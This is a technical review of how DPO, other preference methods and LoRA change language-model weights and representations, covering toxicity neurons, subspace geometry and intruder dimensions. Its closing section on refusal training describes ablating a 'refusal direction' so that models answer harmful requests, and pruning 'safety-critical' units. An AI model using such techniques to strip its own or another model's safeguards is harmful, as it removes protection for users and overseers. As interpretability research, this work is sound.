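A toxic neuron fires when the residual stream points far enough along its key vector. The offset moves the stream away from that region, so the neuron fires less even though its weights are unchanged.

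The offset comes from small changes to many value vectors. In the layers before layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons, most value vectors had shifted in the opposite direction to the offset. Most neurons are inactive on any given input, and GeLU gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation, which reverses the shift when it multiplies the value vector. For example, if a neuron has an activation of −0.05 and training moves its value vector by −0.01 along some direction, the neuron adds 0.0005 along that direction. If all 4,096 neurons in a layer did the same, they would add about 2 units, although no value vector had moved by more than 0.01.

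The toxic neurons were still there, so they were easy to reactivate. Enlarging seven of their key vectors returned toxicity to 0.458 without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Lee and colleagues suspected that preference training makes small, spread-out changes because it penalises divergence from the original model, which SFT usually doesn't. They thought this difference might explain why Jain and colleagues had found localised wrappers after ordinary fine-tuning. Later results don't favour this explanation. SFT also changes nearly every tensor slightly in large models, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from a reinforcement learning run hardly affected how many weights changed.

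A simpler reason to expect an offset comes from the last step of the network. For two candidate next tokens, the difference in log-probability is

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

where $h(x)$ is the final hidden state and $e_y$ is the output matrix's vector for token $y$. Moving $h(x)$ a fixed distance along $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$ widens the gap by the same amount for every prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models with preference data, accordingly describes DPO as adding a nearly constant direction to the final hidden state. For whole answers, the identity holds exactly only at the first token where the two differ. A constant offset is also more plausible for a narrow goal, such as avoiding swear words, than for general helpfulness, where each pair of answers may call for a different direction.

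### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons. If it does, quieting those neurons directly should reproduce most of its effect. They trained GPT-2 medium and three newer models with DPO on the same kind of preference pairs. Then, in each original model, they set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO and measured toxicity with an automatic classifier.

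| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and only about 3% in the other two. The rest came from slight shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training.

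| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Moves towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

In GPT-2, 90% of these neurons had negative activations, which fits the role Lee and colleagues gave to inactive neurons. In Llama, only about half did.

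Patching all four groups reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and in two models it reduced toxicity further. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the groups contain every neuron that moved away from toxicity, a little over half of the total, and leave out every neuron that moved towards it. Patching only those neurons should lower toxicity almost by construction.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test that used no activations from the DPO model. They took the 55% of neurons whose value vectors were most aligned with the probe, positively or negatively, and changed each activation by 1% in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did on all four models, but somewhat worsened a measure of text quality. Small changes across many MLP neurons are therefore enough to match DPO's effect on toxicity, whether or not DPO works in exactly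 this way.

These results mainly correct Lee and colleagues' emphasis. The offset they found still exists, but it seems to push the model's output directly away from toxic words as well as preventing the toxic neurons from firing. Both papers study one narrow behaviour, toxicity, and measure it along a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions on GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another, so they no longer divided neatly into four groups.

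### Do the changes concentrate at some depth?

In the toxicity experiments, later layers contributed more to the reduction, and the first ten or so contributed almost nothing. Yang and colleagues point out that taking their probe from the last layer could by itself produce some of this trend. Projecting an early neuron's output onto a last-layer probe also misses any effect the neuron has by changing what later layers do.

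In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) argues instead that preference training acts through a narrow band of middle layers. Chaudhury copied activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much more the base model then favoured the preferred answer in 80 pairs. A regression on the distance between the two models' activations selected only layer 8 of 16.

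This is weak evidence about DPO. The comparison used Meta's released models, so it mixes the effects of preference training with those of everything else Meta did between the two. Activations copied at layer 8 also include whatever the earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. The regression coefficient for layer 8 was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain.

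DPO's weight changes do not appear to be concentrated at any particular depth. In the released DPO model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined by layer, every layer had a similar share of unchanged weights. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) attribute the sparsity of DPO's weight changes partly to the gradients of preferred and rejected answers cancelling each other.

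### Does DPO reuse structure that SFT replaces?

Two 2026 studies that compare DPO directly with SFT seem at first to disagree. In one, DPO leaves the model's internal geometry almost intact, but in the other, it produces the most unusual update of all the methods tested.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to show either more or less of two behaviours: repetition, where the model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it goes along with the user's stated opinion. For each behaviour and direction, they ran SFT, DPO from the base model, and DPO after SFT.

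They did not compare whole layers. A sparse classifier first selected the MLP neurons whose activations best predicted the behaviour, which left 26 neurons for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. They then found the few directions that captured most of the variation in those neurons' activations, and compared this subspace before and after training:

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\|U_a^\top U_b\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \cos^2\theta_i$$

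The columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two $r$-dimensional subspaces, and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table gives the mean angle from the base model's subspace.

| Behaviour | Training goal | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | More | 27.8° | 3.6° | 36.1° |
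| Repetition | Less | 25.8° | 7.2° | 35.2° |
| Sycophancy | More | 24.7° | 10.1° | 29.0° |
| Sycophancy | Less | 22.0° | 9.7° | 30.9° |

Averaged over the four cases, DPO had an overlap of 0.939 and an angle of 7.64°, compared with 0.745 and 25.07° for SFT. Running DPO after SFT did not restore the original subspace. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry behind a behaviour, while "reward optimization primarily reweights inherited geometry". By reweighting, they mean changing how often the model enters the old subspace or how strongly that subspace affects the output.

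The difference in angle is large and consistent, but DPO also changed the behaviour much less. The paper gives two behaviour scores for each run. For sycophancy, they were 0.370 and 0.474 after the DPO run meant to increase it, and 0.342 and 0.436 after the run meant to reduce it. The two SFT runs ended much further apart, at 0.886 and 0.646 compared with 0.442 and 0.330. For repetition, one score was slightly lower after the DPO run meant to raise it. We would expect little change in a model's geometry when its behaviour barely changes. A fairer test would compare SFT and DPO checkpoints with the same behaviour scores.

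"Rewriting" may also be too strong a word for SFT. Wang and colleagues measured how well the base model's subspace still separated examples with and without the behaviour after training. After SFT, the structure had moved, but the base model's subspace kept 81–97% of the separating power of the new one. The evidence for reweighting is even weaker, because the measures of how the model uses the subspace varied with the behaviour and the estimation method.

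### An update at right angles to SFT

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared weight updates instead in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with six methods, using the same fixed set of answers from a stronger DeepSeek model. Every run applied LoRA only to the attention projections, so the MLPs stayed frozen. The last column of the table gives the smallest angle between the ten strongest output directions of each update and those of the SFT update, as a median over 144 matrices.

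| Method | How it uses the answers | Cosine with SFT | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Imitates only the correct ones | 0.977 | 6.7° |
| RIFT | Weights each answer by its reward | 0.967 | 8.2° |
| Offline GRPO | Compares each answer with its group's average | 0.74 | 18.5° |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token | 0.572 | 26.7° |
| DPO | Learns from pairs of right and wrong answers | 0.06 | 54.6° |

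RFT, which drops wrong answers, and RIFT, which weights answers by reward, changed the network in nearly the same direction as plain SFT. Offline GRPO differed more, especially in the last five layers, where about 80–86% of its update was perpendicular to SFT's. DPO's update was nearly perpendicular to SFT's everywhere. It was also about 13 times smaller and spread over more directions, with an effective rank of 24.5 compared with about 16 for SFT.

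The DPO model's representations also diverged from those of the offline GRPO and DFT models. On 100 GSM8K problems, the CKA between the DPO model and either of the other two started near 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 from layer 25 of 36 onwards, while the CKA between the SFT and RIFT models stayed above 0.99 at every layer. A repeat on Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern, with a low of about 0.62.

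In the conference summary, Nikolich and colleagues call DPO "a genuinely different algorithm". This is hard to judge because the training settings also differed. DPO's learning rate was ten times lower, because training diverged at higher rates, and it had about 1,800 pairs, while the other methods had about 75,000 answers. They analysed the checkpoint after 1,000 steps of 32 examples each. By then, DPO would have gone through its data about 18 times, and SFT through less than half of its data.

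Nikolich and colleagues measured the effect of some of these choices. Changing SFT's learning rate tenfold lowered the cosine between the resulting updates to about 0.55. The learning rate could therefore explain part of the gap between DPO and SFT, but probably not a cosine as low as 0.06.

Two models can reach the same solution even when the cosine between their weight updates is low. Two SFT runs that differed only in random seed had a cosine of 0.07 at DPO's learning rate, yet blending their weights caused no meaningful rise in loss. The DPO and SFT runs shared a seed, so a difference in seed doesn't explain their low cosine.

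The paper also uses the same blending test to argue that DPO is distinct. The reported loss was 2.25 for the RIFT update alone, 3.82 and then 7.06 along the path to the DPO update, and 8.64 for DPO alone. Nikolich and colleagues call this a barrier, but the term normally means that the loss in between is higher than at both ends. The test also scored the final answer directly after the question, which penalised DPO for writing longer solutions.

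Like DPO, online GRPO changes the network in a direction nearly perpendicular to SFT's. Nikolich and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.025 between GRPO and SFT when the model generated its own answers during GRPO training. SFT and its close relatives seem to be similar partly because they imitate the same fixed answers.

### The two results are compatible

The direction of an update is separate from its size. In the mathematics study, the SFT update had a norm of about 2.84, 13 times that of the DPO update, which was therefore about 0.22. The DPO model is 13 times closer to the starting point even if the two updates are perpendicular. In that case, the two trained models are about 2.85 apart, and nearly all of that distance comes from SFT.

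The low CKA scores allow the same reading, since they compare DPO with other trained models and not with the starting model. A score of 0.45 could arise because DPO changed the late layers, or because the other methods changed them and DPO did not. Accuracy suggests the second explanation. Before training, the model solved 94.0% of GSM8K problems. DPO left it at 94.2%, while SFT lowered it to 87.6% and offline GRPO to 87.3%. DPO's lead over the other offline methods, which the paper presents as a gain in accuracy, came mostly from preserving the model's existing ability. A CKA score between the DPO model and the original would show which explanation is correct.

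Taken this way, both studies suggest that DPO keeps the model close to its starting point, and Altaf's figures for OLMo 2 1B suggest the same. But the two studies can't establish that the DPO loss is the reason. One looked at a few dozen MLP neurons and the other at attention updates with the MLPs frozen, and DPO and SFT did not have comparable effects on the model's behaviour in either study.

### Six preference methods on three models

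Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three models with PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO on versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI models.

A linear probe was trained at every layer to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Its input was the difference between the two answers' activations, so chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, with the layer in brackets.

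| Method | Learning rate | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 84.4% (11) | 89.0% (24) | 76.6% (19) |
| PPO | 0.000003 | 84.7% (11) | 89.0% (22) | 76.6% (18) |
| SimPO | 0.0000005 | 84.6% (11) | 89.1% (24) | 76.6% (18) |
| DPO | 0.0000005 | 80.3% (13) | 84.7% (20) | 76.7% (18) |
| ORPO | 0.000005 | 78.6% (25) | 85.4% (22) | 76.9% (18) |
| GRPO | 0.000001 | 94.6% (13) | 94.8% (20) | 81.8% (19) |
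| KTO | 0.0000005 | 95.8% (24) | 97.0% (25) | 92.2% (22) |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in all three models. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM, and PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. The layer where preferences were easiest to read usually moved by no more than four places, but with KTO and ORPO on Llama it moved from layer 11 to layers 24 and 25. The accuracy curves tend to have one peak in the earlier layers and another in the later layers, so a move this large may only mean that the later peak became higher than the earlier one.

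Readable preferences did not lead to better answers. On MT-Bench, a test in which another language model grades the answers out of 10, Llama scored 6.33 before training, 6.31 after KTO and 6.45 after DPO. Only ORPO changed the score much, lowering it to 2.12. Its learning rate was the highest of the six and ten times DPO's, so the drop may have little to do with its objective.

KTO's high scores call for particular caution. Sinha and colleagues took the probe's examples from "the corresponding UltraFeedback data split", and KTO had its own version of the dataset, so the probe's task may have been easier for KTO. They credit KTO's result to a loss that penalises bad answers more heavily than it rewards good ones, but their settings gave both kinds of answer a weight of 1.0, which removes that asymmetry.

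It is also unclear what the probe detects. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) trained an adapter to satisfy a preference objective by adjusting interpretable features. The adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, compared with features for concepts such as honesty. A probe that separates preferred from rejected answers could also be detecting differences in style and formatting.

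Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders to explain the falls in readability. They report that DPO rotated features shared with the original model, while ORPO weakened them. There are reasons to doubt their method for sorting features. They measured the trained model's share of each feature's total vector length, where 0.5 means that the two models have equal shares. In 17 of the 18 runs, the cut-off for calling a feature exclusive to the trained model was exactly 0.5, so a feature with a 51% share would count as new. About 95% of the crosscoder features never activated. Even in better conditions, crosscoders can make shared features look exclusive to one model, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains.

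The study's design limits what it can show about location. All six methods trained LoRA adapters only on the attention projections, so they couldn't make the small changes to MLP value vectors that Lee and colleagues found. Any change in the MLPs' output had to come from a change in their input. All three models had also been instruction-tuned and already encoded preferences before the experiment. The results therefore describe a second round of preference training, and the first round may work differently.

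The PPO runs are the closest substitute for the missing evidence about RLHF, because they used preference data instead of checked mathematical answers. However, the ratings came from AI models rather than people, and PPO barely affected behaviour either, with MT-Bench scores moving by 0.1 points or less. PPO may preserve a model's representations, or these runs may have been too weak to change them.

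## What does LoRA change compared with full fine-tuning?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes only the matrices an engineer selects in advance, and each only along a limited number of directions. Full fine-tuning has neither limit. The two methods can reach the same score on a task with noticeably different weights. When a study compares training objectives using only LoRA, the weight changes it finds therefore reflect LoRA's limits as well as the objectives.

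### The formula and what it fixes in advance

LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n}$$

The rank $r$ is usually small, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ with random values, so the adapter has no effect before training. Together, $A$ and $B$ have $r(m+n)$ trainable parameters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

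The product $BA$ has at most $r$ nonzero singular values. At rank 16, any input perpendicular to the 16 rows of $A$ gives exactly the same output as before training.

The engineer also chooses which matrices get an adapter. The table gives the number of trainable parameters at rank 16 for Llama 3 8B, calculated from the shapes of its matrices.

| Adapted matrices | Trainable parameters | Share of the model |
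|---|---|---|
| Query and value | 6.8 million | 0.08% |
| All four attention matrices | 13.6 million | 0.17% |
| All three MLP matrices | 28.3 million | 0.35% |
| All seven | 41.9 million | 0.52% |

A matrix without an adapter has a weight update of exactly zero, whatever the data or the objective.

HackerNoon's *How Module Type and Rank Impact LoRA’s Effectiveness in Model Training*, a reprint of work by Biderman and colleagues (2024), describes full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B, with all its weights trained further on code. Even at the earliest checkpoint, capturing 90% of the variance in an update took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA typically uses. The rank was higher in the MLPs than in attention, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle. The different shapes of the matrices may explain part of the gap between MLPs and attention, but not the variation with depth,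 which an adapter with the same rank in every layer can't reproduce.

### Intruder dimensions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) compared models that had learned a task about equally well. On MNLI, a language inference task, the small language model RoBERTa-base scored 87.5% after full fine-tuning and 86.8% to 87.4% with LoRA at ranks 1 to 64.

The weights differed more than the scores did. Many of the LoRA matrices had new, strong singular directions that resembled none of the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. A singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix is an intruder if

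$$\max_i |\cos(y_j, x_i)| < \epsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. It may seem odd that a vector can be nearly perpendicular to a complete set of directions. But in 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

LoRA produced many intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. In Llama 2 7B, LoRA adapters produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics produced none.

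More intruders were also associated with more forgetting, which Shuttleworth and colleagues measured as a rise in loss on text similar to the pretraining data. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and this loss was 0.97. For Llama 2 7B, it was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly related to test accuracy in either model.

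Shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix tests whether intruders cause forgetting. In a rank-256 Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, but weaker evidence that they are unnecessary for the task, because the same change to a rank-16 model lowered accuracy by 15%.

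Intruders don't explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning forget different amounts, because LoRA usually forgot less even though full fine-tuning had almost no intruders. LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates, and also when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence and each LoRA update was merged into the weights before the next task.

### What later work confirmed and disputed

*VeFA* (2025), a paper on an alternative to LoRA, found intruders again on several language tasks. It also reports that a few intruders can carry much of the energy in a layer's update, so counting them can be misleading.

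Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict when an intruder appears. A weak update to a matrix blends into its existing directions, while a strong enough one creates a direction of its own. For a matrix with $p$ singular values $\sigma_i$ and a ratio $c$ of its shorter side to its longer one, the critical strength is

$$\bar\theta = D(z_0)^{-1/2}, \qquad D(z) = \varphi(z)\Big[c\,\varphi(z) + \frac{1-c}{z}\Big], \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}$$

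where $z_0$ lies just above the largest singular value. The formula predicts an intruder when the largest singular value of $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ exceeds $\bar\theta$. It assumes that the update's directions are unrelated to those of the original matrix.

The formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of the 9,840 matrices tested. Assigning every matrix the median measured threshold of its adapter did slightly better, at 83%, but that requires measuring the thresholds first, while the formula needs no measurements of intruders. The formula also separated matrices with intruders from those without, with an average AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

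How often LoRA produces intruders varies with the model and the learning rate. With the same recipe at rank 256, they appeared in none of the matrices of OLMo 2 7B, 8–17% of those in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 91% of those in Mistral-7B. Halving Mistral's learning rate reduced the share of its matrices with intruders to 27%. It also reduced the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 4.71 to 1.12 without lowering accuracy on mathematics.

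Full fine-tuning produced intruders in at most 0.5% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to its updates being spread over about 350 to 385 directions, which left the strongest new direction 100 to 200 times below the threshold. Spreading can explain only part of that gap, because for two updates of equal norm it can weaken the strongest direction by a factor of at most about 20, the square root of 385. The full updates were probably also smaller, or overlapped more with existing directions.

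The effect of an update can depend heavily on which matrices receive it. Xie and Alanwar doubled the strength of the Mistral adapter but kept only the part in matrices predicted to exceed their thresholds, and perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340. An update with the same total norm in the remaining matrices raised it to only 39. In Qwen and Llama, the difference was only about 1.5-fold.

In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) found that methods that preserved the original geometry more closely did not reliably forget less. They compared six kinds of adapter, choosing a learning rate for each and averaging over three training seeds. Task scores were often similar, but retention differed more consistently.

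Nearly unchanged singular values are not a sign of careful training either. For a small update in random directions, the change in singular values relative to the change in weights is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(m,n)}}$$

which is only 1.6% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. In Llama, Li and colleagues measured 3–4% for LoRA. They did find one pattern that fits the work on intruders: restoring the strongest original components reduced forgetting more, on average, than restoring weaker ones, with all six methods.

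### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Despite these differences in the weights, LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. On typical post-training datasets, LoRA matched full fine-tuning when it had adapters on all layers, especially the MLPs, and enough parameters to hold what the model learns from the data. Once a small adapter ran out of capacity, it learned more slowly. Very large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help.

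Adapters on attention alone learned less well than adapters on the MLP layers, even with about the same number of parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, MLP adapters at rank 128, with 0.24 billion parameters, learned better than attention adapters at rank 256, with 0.25 billion. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters didn't improve results further. The same ordering appeared in a mixture-of-experts model and in reinforcement learning on mathematics. PEFT's *Method comparison*, a test by the developers of a widely used adapter library, also found higher accuracy from MLP adapters than from query and value adapters with about the same number of parameters.

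Thinking Machines offers an explanation based on how a small training step on one token affects the prediction of another. To a first approximation, the effect depends on the dot product of the two tokens' gradients, which is a sum over the weight matrices $M$:

$$K(i,j) = g_i \cdot g_j = \sum_M g_i^{(M)} \cdot g_j^{(M)}$$

Matrices with more parameters tend to contribute more to this sum, and the MLPs hold about four-fifths of each layer's parameters. Adapters on every matrix approximately preserve the sum, while attention-only adapters leave out most of it. The approximation applies only to a small amount of training, so it plausibly explains early learning but doesn't prove that MLPs store whatever the model learns.

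Reinforcement learning needed much less capacity. Thinking Machines found that even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. It estimates that the reward for each answer supplies about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each would therefore supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

In contrast, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that rank-1 adapters did poorly and that standard LoRA at rank 32 fell short of full training. But its main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The Thinking Machines result is therefore the better guide to what LoRA can achieve.

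### Adapters that start from the main directions

Some LoRA variants control not only which matrices change but also where in each matrix training begins. PiSSA moves the strongest singular components of $W_0$ into $B$ and $A$, and freezes the rest:

$$W = \Big(W_0 - \frac{\alpha}{r}B_0A_0\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B_0$ and $A_0$ are the starting values, so the model again begins unchanged. MiLoRA does the same with the weakest components.

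PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from a weight matrix's strongest components, could suit supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which tends to change the matrix's main directions. It could suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) less well if RLVR mostly avoids changing those directions, as Zhu and colleagues argue. They compared PiSSA with LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA, and at the higher learning rates its training often collapsed early.

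Yin and colleagues found a much larger gap. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after RLVR, for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Adapter starts from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 40.5% |
| Full training | – | 44.9% |
| LoRA | Zero | 42.5% |
| MiLoRA | Weakest components | 18.0% |
| PiSSA | Strongest components | 0.2% |

Yin and colleagues attribute PiSSA's failure to a conflict between reinforcement learning and updates to the main directions. MiLoRA's result is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because MiLoRA starts from the opposite end of the spectrum. PiSSA may also have failed because its steps were too large. It starts with large values in both $B$ and $A$, so a small change to one is multiplied by the large values in the other. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that PiSSA needed a lower learning rate than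 LoRA in every combination of model and task tested.

PiSSA's advantage in SFT is doubtful too. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) varied the learning rate and found that most variants that beat plain LoRA at low rates lost their lead as the rate approached LoRA's best setting. LoRA's average score rose from 54.2 at the lowest rate to 90.8 at the best one. In the SFT comparison by Li and colleagues, PiSSA often forgot more than LoRA. The evidence for choosing PiSSA's learning rate cautiously in reinforcement learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that PiSSA generally suits SFT.

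### How LoRA affects comparisons between objectives

Both Nikolich and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, so their comparisons can't show whether an objective would have changed the MLPs more. Nikolich and colleagues estimated the depth at which each model's prediction settles and found almost no difference between methods, with averages of 35.3 to 36.0 out of 36 layers. They warn against attributing this to the objectives, because the frozen MLPs partly forced it.

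The random starting values matter as well. In the first step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $G$, the two methods make the updates

$$\Delta W_{\text{full}} = -\eta\, G, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{LoRA}} = -\eta \Big(\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big)^2 G A_0^\top A_0$$

as Shuttleworth and colleagues derive. The extra factor $A_0^\top A_0$ restricts LoRA's update to $r$ input directions drawn at random, while the output directions still depend on the gradient.

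This helps explain why Nikolich and colleagues' SFT updates from different seeds had a low cosine similarity. The strongest output directions of the two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the strongest input directions had one of only 0.07. With a shared seed, the updates from SFT and RFT, which imitates only correct answers, had a cosine similarity of 0.996. Some of that similarity comes from the identical starting values.

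Comparisons across layers also need careful interpretation. Nikolich and colleagues found that similarity dropped over the last three layers for every pair of methods, and they treat this as an artefact of small LoRA updates there. But those layers are among the last five, where they report that offline GRPO differs most from SFT, so the artefact could affect that finding too. LoRA also limited every update to rank 32, which could have reduced differences between methods, such as the higher effective rank of their DPO update.

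Many studies don't control these choices well enough to separate their effects from the method's. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced adapter methods and found that only 25 clearly matched all the relevant conditions, such as data, adapted matrices and number of trainable parameters. Only nine reported repeated runs for both the new method and its main rival. Safety research has the same problem. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out that the papers behind two widely cited methods, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, adapted different layers and used different ranks and learning rates.

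LoRA comparisons between objectives are still useful when the adapters, seeds and learning rates match, because those settings then can't explain any remaining difference. Choosing where to place the adapters can even be an advantage, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests of which layers are worth training. But showing that an objective naturally acts at a certain depth or in a certain component requires a run in which every weight can change.

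## Where in the network does refusal training act?

Refusal training produces a signal in the residual stream that researchers can control most easily from the middle layers. They have much less evidence about which weight changes create that signal. Most studies have examined finished chat models, so it is hard to tell whether the location depends on the training method.

### A single direction

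The best-known result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the chat-template tokens that follow the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

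$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_i^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$ for prompt $x$, and $H$ and $S$ are the sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The formula gives one candidate direction for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that most affected refusal while changing little else.

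They then tested whether the direction causes refusal. When they removed it from the residual stream throughout the network, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Adding the direction at one layer gives more information about location than removing it everywhere. But the search excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction there might only block the words that open a refusal, such as "I cannot". Later work also points to the middle layers. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers, directions from layers 7 to 10 had the largest effects.

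A system prompt can also stop a model from complying, even after the direction is removed. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe answers to 79.9% of 159 harmful test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, although further analysis suggested that its wording doesn't fully explain the difference. Including Qwen 7B's minimal system prompt had little effect.

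### Safety layers and safety-critical units

Other work from 2024 tried to locate safety behaviour in particular layers or weights. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identified a band of consecutive middle layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious questions from normal ones. Freezing such layers is also a proposed defence against harmful fine-tuning. This is evidence about where a model tells the two kinds of question apart, which may not be where training changed the weights most.

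*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning* (2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions, and ran parallel experiments on small transformers trained on artificial data. Safety training made the activations for safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem note in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) that this took only minimal changes to the MLP weights. DPO also made GPT-2 less toxic through small weight changes. Because the safety study focused on MLPs, it can't establish that attention mattered less.

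*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) searched for individual weights that matter for safety in particular. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, did the same for whole neurons and channels. They scored each unit by how much its activation $x_j$ varied across a set of prompts, multiplied by the squared size of the weights that read it:

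$$I_j = \mathrm{Var}(x_j)\,\|W_{:,j}\|^2$$

Li and Kim scored each unit separately on safety prompts and general tasks. Units with a high safety score relative to their general score were candidates for the "safety-critical" category. The table shows the effect of removing each kind of unit. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers unsafely, measured here without a system prompt.

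| Model | Units removed | Share of units | ASR | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | None | – | 18% | 58.3% |
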